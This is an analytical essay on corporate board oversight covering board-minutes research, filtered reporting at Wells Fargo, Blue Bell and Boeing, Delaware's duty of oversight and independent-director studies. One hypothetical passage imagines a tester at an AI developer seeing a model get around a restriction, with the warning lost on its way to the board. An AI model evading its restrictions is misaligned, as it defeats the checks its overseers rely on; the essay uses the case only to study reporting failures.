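Accounts of the study differ on two numbers. Matt Nesvisky counts nine companies in *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), his summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, but gives the same 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings as the full paper. The figures above cover board meetings at all eleven companies but committee meetings at only nine, because the other two didn't supply committee minutes. The 2011 abstract gives the rate of disagreement with the CEO as 3.3%, which is the share of votes that weren't unanimous. The 2013 abstract gives the correct figure of 2.5%.

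Another error in the working paper makes the boards look more passive than they were. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach wrote that boards received updates more often than they made decisions, and Nesvisky repeats this. But the results by topic add up to 1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates, so Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach seem to have swapped the labels. Updates did outnumber decisions two to one on business issues.

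Many of the supervisory issues were formalities, such as approving the minutes of the last meeting. Excluding all 361 formal items lowers the supervisory share from 69% to 64% and raises the rate of votes that departed from the CEO's proposal to only about 3%, so formalities don't explain the results. Strategy was a separate topic just 15 times in 2,459.

The 63% figure depends heavily on how many issues a meeting covers. Boards took an active step on 19.2% of issues, and the average meeting covered about six. If the active steps had been spread randomly across issues, nearly three-quarters of six-issue meetings would have included at least one.

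### One proposal at a time

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that boards are "active monitors", which mostly supervise but step in when something worries them. Two of the companies they studied asked their boards to approve costly early-retirement plans. At one, directors asked which employees could retire early and which professions the company would hire to replace them, and approved the plan only at the next meeting, after getting answers. At the other, the CEO gave a single cost figure without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once.

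Boards also used their power to remove CEOs. Four of the eleven companies replaced their CEO that year or were in the process of doing so, and at least two of the four CEOs left under board pressure, although the departures could have looked voluntary to outsiders.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach use the minutes to test theories of boards. The models of Adams and Ferreira and of Harris and Raviv assume that boards choose among projects, but the boards in the minutes almost never did. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also treat the rarity of disagreement as evidence against both models. This is less convincing for Adams and Ferreira's model, where monitoring is so weak that the board also seldom overrules the CEO.

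The same figures can illustrate agenda control. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed what happens when officials put a single spending proposal to voters, and their reasoning also applies to boards. Suppose directors think the new chemicals plant should cost £50 million, and that they mind every million above or below that equally. If the only alternative is no plant, they will prefer any plant that costs less than £100 million. A CEO who wants the biggest plant possible can propose £95 million and win a unanimous vote. The minutes would show one option and no disagreement, even though the directors would have chosen a £50 million plant if they had seen that option.

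The board has some power even here, because the CEO can't ask for £120 million. Its power depends on what happens if it refuses. If the company would otherwise build a £40 million plant, directors will reject anything above £60 million.

Some of what happened in the Israeli boardrooms looks like agenda control. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the CEO kept the board informed about the candidates, then chose one himself and announced the choice as an update. The board voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. At two other companies, directors thought the CEO's budget was far too high. One board insisted on cuts, but the other approved the budget after the CEO said its intervention was close to a vote of no confidence in him.

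But directors didn't always want a choice. Those who asked for alternatives usually wanted management's recommendation too. When one board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions that would change the financial reports dramatically, it told the people in dispute to agree on one set and come back. It decided only after several months, when it had no other option.

The single-option figure therefore probably reflects part-time directors' preferences as well as management's power. A board could weaken management's control of the agenda and still get its advice by asking for its recommendation, the best alternative it rejected, and its reasons. Pantelides's checklist for decision papers already includes the options and their benefits, risks and costs.

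### What the minutes leave out

The minutes leave out conversations held before the meeting unless someone mentioned them there. If a director objects to a plan by phone and the CEO then drops it or persuades the director, the minutes show no disagreement. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach think most of a board's work happens in the boardroom, but in their summary of the study they suggest that CEOs may find it harder to win a large board's support before a meeting, which implies that some CEOs try.

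Researchers cannot tell whether directors received the information they asked for, because companies often send it between meetings. Subjects that management keeps off the agenda are even harder to detect. At one company, the operational indicators got so bad that the CEO stopped reporting them to the board, according to an account of his departure that draws on interviews with directors.

These companies also differ from most others. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting, and the law barred the CEO from sitting on the board. The paper predicts that better-paid directors would be more active, but it notes that Mace and others who interviewed American directors described similar deference to the CEO.

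The study would be hard to repeat in the United States. Mondaq's *Corporate Governance Field Guide*, written by lawyers, tells companies that board minutes are not a transcript and that shareholders may obtain them through litigation.

### More work in committees

The odds that the Israeli directors would ask for more information about an issue were about 70% lower at a full board meeting than in a committee, after allowing for who attended. Each additional director who attended raised by about 20% the odds of a vote that departed from the CEO's proposal. *Does the Gender of Directors Matter?* (Schwartz-Ziv, 2012), a separate paper on the same 402 meetings, found that boards were about twice as likely to request information and to take an initiative when at least three men and three women attended.

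Boards asked for less information when outside directors made up a larger share of the meeting. The study counts civil servants as insiders, along with company employees, so this isn't a clean test of independence. Still, it suggests that people with some inside knowledge find it easier to ask questions.

American boards have moved more of their work into committees. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2015) measures this in director-meetings, the number of directors multiplied by the number of times they meet, for between 1,500 and 5,000 companies a year from 1996 to 2010. Committees' share of all director-meetings rose from 36% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for listed companies, to 47% afterwards. Among companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, the share of committee activity without any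 insiders rose from 21% to 41%. The data cover committee membership, so executives may still have attended as guests.

Independent directors therefore spend more time in settings where the CEO can't easily stop them from speaking frankly, but where fewer people know the business first-hand. The paper links more board activity to lower company value, mainly where committees do more of the work and independent directors meet insiders less. Boards also meet more often after poor results, which could produce the same pattern. The three economists tried to correct for this using how active each director had been on other boards, but call their draft "very preliminary".

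Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, studied how boards divided committee work at S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006, excluding banks and utilities. They called a board "internally busy" if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees (audit, compensation and nominating). These boards monitored better. They were more likely to replace the CEO after poor performance, they gave CEOs less pay above what the company's circumstances would predict, and their companies manipulated earnings less.

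Their companies also made worse acquisitions, with share price reactions to deal announcements 1.5 percentage points less favourable. The companies also had a lower Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. The loss was about 2 points at companies that needed little strategic advice and about 12 points at complex ones that needed a lot.

Faleye and colleagues attribute this to limited time. An extra committee adds little to a director's pay or prestige, so directors take the hours from advising rather than from monitoring, which they protect because they fear lawsuits. Companies were worth more when some independent directors sat on none of the three committees, but only if those directors had served for more than a year, which fits the idea that outsiders need time to learn a business. Companies choose their own committees, so the selection problem applies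 here too, though Faleye and colleagues report that their results hold after several corrections for it.

### Could the gap be useful?

In Board Agenda, Niamh Brennan and Collette Kirwan, academics at University College Dublin, and John Redmond, company secretary of the Electricity Supply Board, argue that boards are effective because their independent directors know less than management. They reason that directors who knew everything managers know would have no important questions they couldn't answer themselves. Most writers on boards treat this information asymmetry as a defect.

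Much of what managers know is tacit, meaning it comes from direct experience and is hard to put into words. Directors have only papers, reports and presentations. To win the board's approval, managers have to turn their judgement into an explicit case that someone outside the business can follow, and in doing so they account for their actions. Brennan and her co-authors accept that some failures happen because managers deliberately withhold information, but they object to the idea that directors should know as much as managers do.

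The argument is right that explaining a decision to outsiders can expose its weak points. A manager who has to justify a plant to eleven people from outside the chemicals industry may notice that the sales forecast depends on one customer. The argument also gives a reason to keep directors at some distance from daily operations, since people who share all of management's experience may also share its assumptions.

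A larger gap isn't necessarily better. Directors who knew everything about the plant could still vote against it, because they have different aims from the CEO's and answer to shareholders. Directors also need some knowledge to ask useful questions. If they had never heard of the plant's safety record, they couldn't ask about it, and management wouldn't have to explain it.

Brennan and her co-authors offer no data, and the minutes give their argument only limited support. The Israeli boards asked for more information on 8% of issues on average, ranging from 1% at one company to 21% at another. Managers at both companies knew far more about their company than the directors did. In the early-retirement cases, both boards also knew less than the CEO, but only one made its CEO explain who would leave and whom the company would hire instead.

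## How bad news is lost before it reaches the board

Agenda control applies only to problems that senior managers know about. Many problems never reach them, because someone lower down decides they are too minor, too uncertain or too embarrassing to pass on. *Filtered reporting* is the loss, delay or softening of information as it moves up through an organisation. Some of it is deliberate, but much of it comes from small, defensible decisions by people who each know only some of the facts.

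### Four people and one warning

Suppose a tester at an AI developer runs a model evaluation and sees the model get around a restriction. She has to decide whether this is a fault in the test or something worth reporting. Her team leader receives dozens of such reports and picks some for a weekly summary. The head of safety picks a few items from the summary for the CEO, who decides what to tell the board.

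If a warning must pass through four people to reach the board, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, the chance that it reaches the board is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, even if nobody lies. For the board to hear 90% of warnings, each person would have to pass on more than 97% of the warnings they receive.

If ten such warnings arise separately, the board is almost certain to hear at least one. But on average it will hear four, so it will think the problem is less than half as common as it is. If all ten go through one manager who doesn't believe them, the board may hear none.

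Directors can also infer less from silence than they might think. Suppose they put the chance of a serious fault at 20%, and staff would certainly notice one. If every warning reached the board, hearing nothing would rule the fault out. With this chain, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to about 13%.

The 41% figure assumes that the four people judge independently. If they all apply the same rule, everything the tester reports will reach the board, which will then hear 80% of warnings. This is one argument for a written list of events that must go to the board. People also probably pass on a clear emergency almost every time and an ambiguous early sign much less often, so boards mainly miss the signs that would have given them time to act.

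### What researchers have measured

People are reluctant to deliver bad news, even when they didn't cause it. In a 1970 study by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, students asked to take a message for another student passed on good news more readily than bad. Ambition seems to increase this reluctance. William Read found in 1962 that the more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurately his superior understood his problems, although trust between the two weakened the effect.

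Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% of them recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. Forty interviews can't establish how often people keep quiet, and a single issue in a whole career was enough to count toward the 85%. The reasons are more informative, because most concerned relationships at work rather than a wish to hide wrongdoing.

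S.P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki (2009) tested whether top managers delay giving investors bad news. They couldn't observe what managers knew, so they looked at how share prices moved when companies changed their dividends or issued earnings forecasts. If managers release good news as it arrives but save up bad news until there is too much to hide, prices should rise in small steps and occasionally fall sharply. Kothari and colleagues found that prices fell more on bad announcements than they rose on good ones, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

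The evidence from investors' reactions is indirect, since investors might react more strongly to bad news for other reasons. It also doesn't show that directors are uninformed, because a board may know about a problem for months and agree with the CEO that it is too early to announce it. The findings on employee silence don't measure what directors hear either, since they concern what employees tell their immediate bosses.

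A 2005 paper by James Westphal and Michael Bednar does concern boards, but it covers what happens after the news arrives. It is based on a survey of independent directors at medium-sized American companies. When a company was doing badly, directors underestimated how many colleagues shared their worries about its strategy, which made them less likely to speak up. A warning that gets through all four levels can therefore still fail if directors keep their concerns to themselves.

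### Wells Fargo: 230 or 2,522

Employees at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, because they were under heavy pressure to meet sales goals. The bank dismissed many of these employees. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) lets outsiders compare the bank's internal numbers on the dismissals with what its directors heard, which is rarely possible. Four independent directors oversaw the investigation, and the law firm Shearman & Sterling interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents for it.

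| Date | What people inside the bank knew | What directors heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Internal investigators concluded that staff cheated for fear of losing their jobs | Audit committee papers mentioned "gaming" of sales figures |
| February 2013 | The HR director received a table showing 935 dismissals and resignations in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012 | Quarterly audit papers listed sales cases alongside other misconduct |
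| Late 2013 | The CEO, John Stumpf, learned of about 1,000 dismissals a year | No warning that this was a significant risk |
| February to April 2014 | The chief risk officer learned of about 1,000 dismissals in 2013 | Sales practices were a "high" risk |
| February 2015 | Senior managers thought the problem was easing | The risk was now "medium" |
| May 2015 | Internal investigators had counted 1,229 for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014 | 230 dismissals |
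| May 2016 | | The audit committee received figures of 1,327 for 2014 and 960 for 2015 |
| September 2016 | | About 5,300 dismissals since 2011 |

The 2004 report, which recommended reducing or dropping sales goals, went to the chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer, among others. A few months later, a memorandum to Carrie Tolstedt, then head of the regional bank, omitted the report's contents.

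In the following years, each department judged the problem by its own standard. Lawyers looked at the cost of lawsuits from dismissed employees, which was low. Auditors tested whether the bank's controls caught cheating employees and found that they did. HR had a great deal of information about individual cases but no way to add them up. Nobody made an obvious mistake by these standards, but no department asked why so many employees cheated.

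Several executives knew the total and thought it was low. Stumpf took 1% of staff losing their jobs each year as evidence that 99% were doing the right thing. Reporting rules can't easily prevent this kind of filtering by interpretation, because the executives had the number but misjudged what it meant.

By 2015 some of the filtering looks deliberate. After the Los Angeles City Attorney sued, the board's risk committee asked how many employees the whole division had dismissed. Stumpf told the people drafting the committee's paper to include the number, and a draft put it at about 1% of staff. During a call between lawyers and Tolstedt's team, someone removed it. Everyone on the call who agreed to an interview said they couldn't remember why. The investigators think the most likely explanation is that Tolstedt's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, called the figure unreliable and Tolstedt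 backed her, although the head of internal investigations had defended it.

The committee instead heard that one investigation, which began in Southern California, had led to 230 dismissals. That is 9% of the 2,522 departures internal investigators had counted for the same two years. Several directors left the meeting believing the problem was largely local.

Adams and Ferreira's theory of friendly boards partly fits this episode. The independent directors thought Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had probably withheld information so that they could deal with the problem on their own terms, which resembles the private benefit of control in the model. This is an inference, because Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. But unlike directors in the model, who don't know what information to ask for, the Wells Fargo directors knew exactly what to ask for and still didn't get it, because the executives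 whose division was in question helped to write the answer. The committee might have got the number if the investigators who counted the cases had presented it themselves.

Tolstedt was not the only reason for the gap. The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, learned of the 1,000 dismissals in April 2014 and briefed the board on sales practices later that month, but directors did not hear of large-scale dismissals until 13 months later. Stumpf, who chaired the board, had known since late 2013, so in that sense the information asymmetry was between him and the other directors.

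Critics doubted that directors could judge themselves. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) noted that ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had recommended voting against all four directors in charge. Eleanor Bloxham argued in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017) that their report mostly ignored the board's own role. The directors did concede that they should have demanded more detailed plans and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

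The directors' own chronology supports the critics on two points. The audit committee received figures showing almost 2,300 dismissals in two years, four months before September 2016, when the directors emphasise they first learned of all 5,300. And missing information can't explain why Tolstedt ran the division until July 2016, 15 months after the chair of the risk committee complained about her reporting.

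Bad news can also go unnoticed after it reaches the board. Quarterly reports to the audit committee had mentioned sales misconduct since at least 2002, but they were 50 to 150 pages long and grouped it with matters such as embezzlement and expense fraud. Managers never marked it as important, and the board began to treat it as a serious risk only after the *Los Angeles Times* wrote about it in 2013.

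### The duty of oversight

American law gives directors some responsibility for what they don't know. This law comes mainly from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. In a 1963 case about price-fixing at the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors didn't have to set up a system to find wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect.

Chancellor William Allen moved away from that view in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this *duty of oversight* in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up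 and consciously ignore the information it provides.

Shareholders who sue directors over failed oversight must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. An ineffective system or a poor decision isn't enough. Courts call this possibly the hardest claim in corporate law to win (Shearman & Sterling, *Mission Critical Board Oversight*, 2021). Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. A board that asks for the number of dismissals and is told 230 is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one that never asks.

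A duty to respond to warnings could give directors a reason to avoid hearing them. The requirement to set up a system for reporting warnings to the board counters this incentive, but before 2019 a company could meet it fairly easily. Two cases about physical safety made the requirement harder to meet.

Neither case went to trial. In both, directors asked the judge to dismiss the suit, and when deciding such a request a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. The account of who knew what at Blue Bell and Boeing is therefore what shareholders alleged, though they had obtained internal documents before suing.

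### Blue Bell: a system that stopped at management

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, sold little besides ice cream. In 2015 listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, contaminated its products, and three people died. The company recalled everything it sold, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

According to the shareholders' complaint, Blue Bell's managers received repeated positive tests for listeria during the two years before the recall. Board minutes from that period recorded no discussion of them. The directors had heard some good news about food safety from management, but not the reports that contradicted it. They had no food safety committee, no rule that managers must report on food safety, and no regular time to discuss it. According to the complaint, the directors first discussed listeria after the recall had begun.

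The lower court dismissed the case because Blue Bell had safety systems, including sanitation manuals, outside auditors and government inspections, and laboratory results went to managers. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for the company's most important risks, and that complying with food regulations and discussing operations in general terms didn't amount to one. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* summarises the test as oversight of "mission critical" issues. Courts have since applied the test to a drug developer's regulatory compliance and a car-parts company's financial reporting.

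The two courts disagreed about how far up the company the reporting has to go. The warnings at Blue Bell allegedly passed from the laboratory to management and stopped there, so more testing would not have informed the directors. A scheduled board agenda item on food safety might have, because a manager could then have withheld the positive test results only by omitting them from a discussion of food safety.

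The shareholders settled for $60 million in 2020. Prosecutors separately charged the former CEO, Paul Kruse, with concealing the contamination from customers. The jury could not agree on a verdict in 2022, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2023. The court never decided whether he had deliberately kept the results from the board.

### Boeing: before and after the first crash

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. Some people at Boeing had known for years that MCAS could be dangerous. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, and had described the result as catastrophic.

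In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the shareholders' claims against Boeing's directors go ahead (*In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*, 2021). The D&O Diary (2021) divides the alleged failures into those before and after the first crash.

According to the complaint, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crash, and its audit committee concentrated on financial risks. Directors mostly discussed the 737 MAX's production and sales. Managers decided when to mention safety to the board, and employees' safety complaints went to a management-level review body with no link to the directors. The complaint described a company that, like Blue Bell, had safety procedures but no reliable way for safety information to reach its directors.

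The allegations about the months after the crash are different, because by then every director knew that a new aircraft had crashed. The complaint says the then CEO, Dennis Muilenburg, presented the crash to the board largely as a public relations problem. The board first held a call about it more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors postponed their own investigation until regulators had finished theirs. Zurn called the crash a red flag about MCAS "that the board should have heeded but instead ignored", as Insurance Journal's *Judge Rules Boeing Directors Must Face Shareholder Claims Over 737 MAX* (2021) reported.

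The second allegation involves more than filtered reporting, because the directors could have asked Boeing's engineers or outside experts for their own explanations. Muilenburg had a great deal of control only over the explanation the directors heard. A board that gets all its facts from one person may fail to act even on a widely reported event.

Boeing stressed that the case was at a preliminary stage, and the parties settled for $237.5 million before it got much further. Insurers paid the settlement, not the directors. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation or product safety and to create an ombudsperson employees could take safety concerns to.

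### Executives and the duty to report upwards

Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* explains. At the time, no Delaware court had clearly held that officers owe a duty of oversight like the one directors owe. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that they do, in a case where McDonald's shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster ruled that officers must collect information about their areas of responsibility, and must deal with red flags or report them to the CEO or the board.

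This ruling is directly relevant to filtered reporting because it places a duty on the people who do the filtering. Most officers are responsible only for their own area, although an especially serious warning from elsewhere may also count. Shareholders must still prove bad faith, so an executive who honestly thinks that 1,000 dismissals a year is normal for a large bank doesn't breach the duty by keeping the figure to himself. The ruling also doesn't cover the tester or the team leader in the four-level example, who together account for about 60% of the lost warnings. Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors about five weeks later because the board had responded once it learned of the problem.

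Such failures have been harder to discover since March 2025, when Delaware's legislature narrowed the company records that shareholders can inspect before suing, though it left the duty of oversight unchanged. Shareholders can now mainly inspect formal documents, such as board minutes and the materials directors received, unless the company lacks them or the shareholders meet a high standard of proof. Emails, which played a large part in the Boeing complaint, are much harder to obtain. Shareholders can still show that a board never discussed safety, because the minutes won't mention it. They will find it harder to show what managers knew at the time, and so whether anyone filtered what the board was told.

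The change also makes minutes and board papers more valuable as a defence. A company can protect its directors by putting safety on every agenda and recording that they discussed it. This may improve oversight, or just add pages to the board pack that directors don't read.

Lawyers have begun to apply these cases to AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says that employees in most organisations use AI agents without approval and that directors are often unaware of it. Citing Australian and British law alongside *Caremark* and *Marchand*, it argues that directors still ought to know about harm from such use. "Ought to know" is too strict a standard for Delaware, where shareholders must show that directors knowingly neglected their duty. The argument is more convincing for a company whose main product is AI, since a court could easily regard the safety of its models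 as mission critical.

Delaware judges have mostly enforced directors' duty of oversight where a company broke the law or ignored its regulator. Blue Bell and Boeing, for example, both had safety regulators. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery was reluctant to extend the duty to ordinary business risk. If an AI model is dangerous in a way that no law forbids, directors who never heard about the danger might therefore face no liability.

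### Failures that became public

The failures at Wells Fargo, Blue Bell and Boeing are well known because they caused scandals or deaths. These cases show how warnings get lost, but not how often. If a team leader wrongly drops a warning and the fault turns out to be harmless, nobody investigates. If a warning reaches the board and the directors fix the problem, there is usually no lawsuit and no published timeline.

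The cases may also make managers' decisions look worse than they were. Before 2014, Wells Fargo's managers sent the board a list of 20 to 40 risks every quarter, and most of those risks never became scandals. A rule that put sales practices at the top of the list might have put many other risks there too. To judge the managers fairly, a researcher would need to see the warnings that looked equally serious at the time and came to nothing.

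The Israeli board minutes are a better guide to ordinary companies, because Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach didn't choose the eleven companies for their failures. But only interviews revealed that one CEO had stopped reporting bad indicators, and the minutes alone couldn't show whether managers at the other ten companies had done the same.

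## How much independent directors know, and what ignorance costs

Board minutes record only what people said, not how much directors know, so economists have looked for two kinds of indirect evidence. If independent directors know too little to do their job, a company that has to add more of them should do worse. If they know much less than executives, they should make less money than executives do when trading the company's shares.

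### Rules that changed some boards and not others

Decades of studies comparing companies with more and fewer independent directors have found no reliable difference in performance. Tung (2011) discusses two possible reasons in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*. The legal definition of independence may be too loose, since it rules out financial and family ties but not friendships. Or independent directors may help some companies and harm others, depending on how hard it is for an outsider to learn what is happening inside the company (its *information cost*).

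Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested the second idea using rules introduced after the collapse of Enron. The energy trader had failed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, even though 11 of its 14 directors were independent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then required most listed companies to have independent majorities on their full boards, generally by October 2004.

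*Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2014) compares companies that already met the rule requiring a majority of independent directors with companies that had to change their boards. About 30% of the sample fell short of the rule in 2000. At these companies, independent directors rose from 40% of the board to 58% by 2004, while at the companies that already complied they rose from 72% to 74%. Because the companies that fell short didn't choose the change, the comparison avoids much of the selection problem.

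Duchin and colleagues used the audit committee rule to predict how much each company's share of independent directors would rise, based on whether the company already met the rule before it existed. They then compared the predicted rise with the change in the company's performance. The prediction leaves out changes that companies made for their own reasons, so those changes can't distort the result.

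### Measuring information cost

Duchin and colleagues estimated how hard a company is to understand by looking at the analysts who forecast its earnings for investors. They measured how many analysts followed the company, how far the forecasts were from actual earnings, and how much the analysts disagreed. A company with fifteen analysts whose forecasts differ by a cent a share would count as easy to understand, while one with two analysts who disagree and are both badly wrong would count as hard.

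Applying findings about analysts to directors is an assumption, since directors can see internal budgets and question managers, which most analysts can't. Still, a business that specialists struggle to forecast from outside is probably hard for a part-time director to understand too.

Forecast errors also combine information asymmetry with uncertainty that everyone shares. An airline could be classified as hard to understand just because nobody can predict fuel prices. If such misclassifications are random, they make the difference between easy-to-understand and hard-to-understand companies look smaller than it is.

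A more serious limitation for safety is that these measures cover only earnings. A large aircraft maker with many analysts and a steady order book would count as easy to understand, even if only its test pilots knew about a dangerous piece of software.

### Two effects that cancel out

In simplified form, Duchin and colleagues estimated

Δ*V* = *β*Δ*I* + *γ*(*C* × Δ*I*) + other influences,

where Δ*V* is the change in performance, Δ*I* is the predicted change in the share of independent directors, and *C* is information cost. The effect of adding independent directors is therefore *β* + *γC*, which depends on the company. They found that *γ* was negative. Performance improved when outsiders joined the boards of companies with low information cost, and it got worse at companies with high information cost.

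A hypothetical example shows how earlier researchers could have missed this. Suppose *C* is 1, 2 or 3, and adding ten percentage points of independent directors changes annual profit by 4 − 2*C* million dollars. Profit then rises by $2 million where information is easy to get (*C* = 1), doesn't change where *C* = 2, and falls by $2 million where information is hard to get (*C* = 3). If the three groups are equally common, the average change is zero, the same result a researcher would find if independent directors had no effect at any company. A sample with more well-followed companies would have a positive average, so studies of different samples could easily contradict each other.

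The losses fit the theories of Raheja and of Harris and Raviv, in which independent directors have better motives than executives but less information. Directors who don't understand a business may reject a good project because they can't tell it from a bad one. If a new independent director replaces an executive, the board loses someone who knew the business. The CEO may also tell a more independent board less, as Adams and Ferreira predict.

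Duchin and colleagues found that companies choose their boards as if they knew that outsiders are less useful where information is hard to get. But the new rules helped companies where information was easy to get, which could not have happened if those companies had all already chosen the boards that suited them best. Some of them must have had too few independent directors, perhaps because their CEOs preferred it that way.

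### What would break the result

The method works only if breaking the audit committee rule affected a company's later performance solely by changing its board. But Sarbanes-Oxley also imposed many other duties, including new ones on internal financial controls, which may have been more expensive for companies that were hard to understand.

The companies that had to change were also smaller and younger than the others in Armstrong's sample, and their share prices were more volatile. The years after 2000 were especially bad for young technology companies. These differences could explain Duchin's result only if companies that both did not already meet the rule and were hard to understand did especially badly for reasons unrelated to their boards. That could be true of young technology companies with few outside directors and few analysts following them.

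Other researchers have used the same wave of rules to explain changes in CEO pay, credit risk and earnings manipulation. This is a problem if the legislation caused some of those changes directly rather than through new directors, because they could then have affected performance independently of the board.

At least one of these other results is fragile. Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein reported in 2009 that CEO pay fell about 17% more at companies that had to make their boards independent. In 2012, Katherine Guthrie, Jan Sokolowsky and Kam-Ming Wan showed that two companies out of 865 accounted for about three-quarters of that effect. In 2023, Davidson Heath and colleagues showed that when many researchers use the same event to test different outcomes, some will find an effect by chance. They re-examined two events other than the board rules, and many published results about those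 events were no longer statistically significant after a correction for this.

This is a reason to trust the direction of Duchin and colleagues' result more than its exact size, though it doesn't refute them. The direction has some separate support from several other studies, which found that companies with greater information asymmetry had fewer independent directors before anyone forced them to change.

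### Can companies close the gap?

Duchin and colleagues treat information cost as a feature of a company's business. Armstrong and colleagues use the rule changes to test whether companies can lower it.

Researchers can estimate information asymmetry from share trading. Dealers sometimes lose money to traders who know more about the company, and they cover these losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Researchers estimate how much of the gap comes from this risk by looking at how far prices move after unexpected orders.

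Armstrong and colleagues predicted each company's change in board independence from the number of independent directors it had to add to reach a majority. A board of five with two independent directors needed one more, or 20% of the board, while a board of twenty with eight needed three more, or 15%. Across 1,849 companies, going from no independent directors to a fully independent board had an estimated effect of −0.361 on the logarithm of information asymmetry. For the typical increase of 18 percentage points, this implies a fall in information asymmetry of about 6% (e^(−0.361 × 0.18) − 1).

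Managers at these companies also issued earnings forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the companies. The quality of the accounts didn't clearly improve. Some companies became more transparent before changing their boards, perhaps to attract candidates, and others did so after, perhaps because the new directors demanded it.

A placebo test helps separate the effect of the exchanges' rule requiring a majority of independent directors from the effects of Sarbanes-Oxley. Companies with a majority owner were exempt from the rule but still had to follow Sarbanes-Oxley. Armstrong and colleagues paired 328 of them with similar companies that had no exemption. Information asymmetry fell more and analyst coverage rose more at the companies without the exemption, so the board rule itself seems to have mattered. The test can't isolate the effect of the audit committee rule in Duchin's result,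 because that rule was part of Sarbanes-Oxley and applied to both groups.

Information asymmetry fell more at companies that complied by enlarging their boards than at those that complied by shrinking them. The 308 companies that enlarged their boards added about two independent directors each, while the 145 that shrank theirs mainly removed executives and directors with business ties. One possible reason for the difference is that the companies that enlarged their boards kept most of their insiders, who could explain the business to the new directors.

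Some managers may have resisted. At companies where managers were probably well protected, because they owned many shares or because most independent directors had joined under the current CEO, management's forecasts became less precise after the rule change, as Adams and Ferreira's theory would predict. But the evidence is weak, because Armstrong and colleagues found no clear sign of resistance in their other measures of transparency.

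They also expected transparency to improve less at companies that were hard to understand, but found only modest evidence of this. This seems to conflict with Duchin's result, because if companies can make themselves easier to understand, adding outsiders shouldn't hurt the difficult ones. One explanation is that a 6% reduction leaves most of the information gap in place. Another is that the two studies measure different gaps. Bid and ask prices reflect how much more some investors know than others, and that gap could narrow without the board becoming better informed.

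Armstrong and colleagues argue that public information helps directors too. Managers risk lawsuits and regulatory action if they mislead the public, so directors have more reason to believe a published forecast than a private briefing. A published forecast also makes the internal budget behind it more credible. The argument works well for financial information, but companies rarely publish forecasts of safety problems.

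A board can draw different conclusions from the two studies. If the effort outsiders need to understand a company is fixed, a company that is hard to understand should keep more insiders on its board. If that effort depends partly on management, the board can demand clearer reporting before it concludes that outsiders can't understand the company well enough to oversee it. Armstrong's results show that boards can get clearer reporting, but the change over four years was small, at least for financial information.

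### Attention and travel

Some researchers have studied events that change how well directors can follow a company without changing who the directors are. Antonio Falato, Dalida Kadyrzhanova and Ugur Lel (2014) used the deaths of directors and CEOs. When a director dies, some of the remaining directors have to take on more committee work and have less time for the other boards they sit on. Investors marked down the shares of companies that shared a director with the affected board, but only if that director had to take on the extra work.

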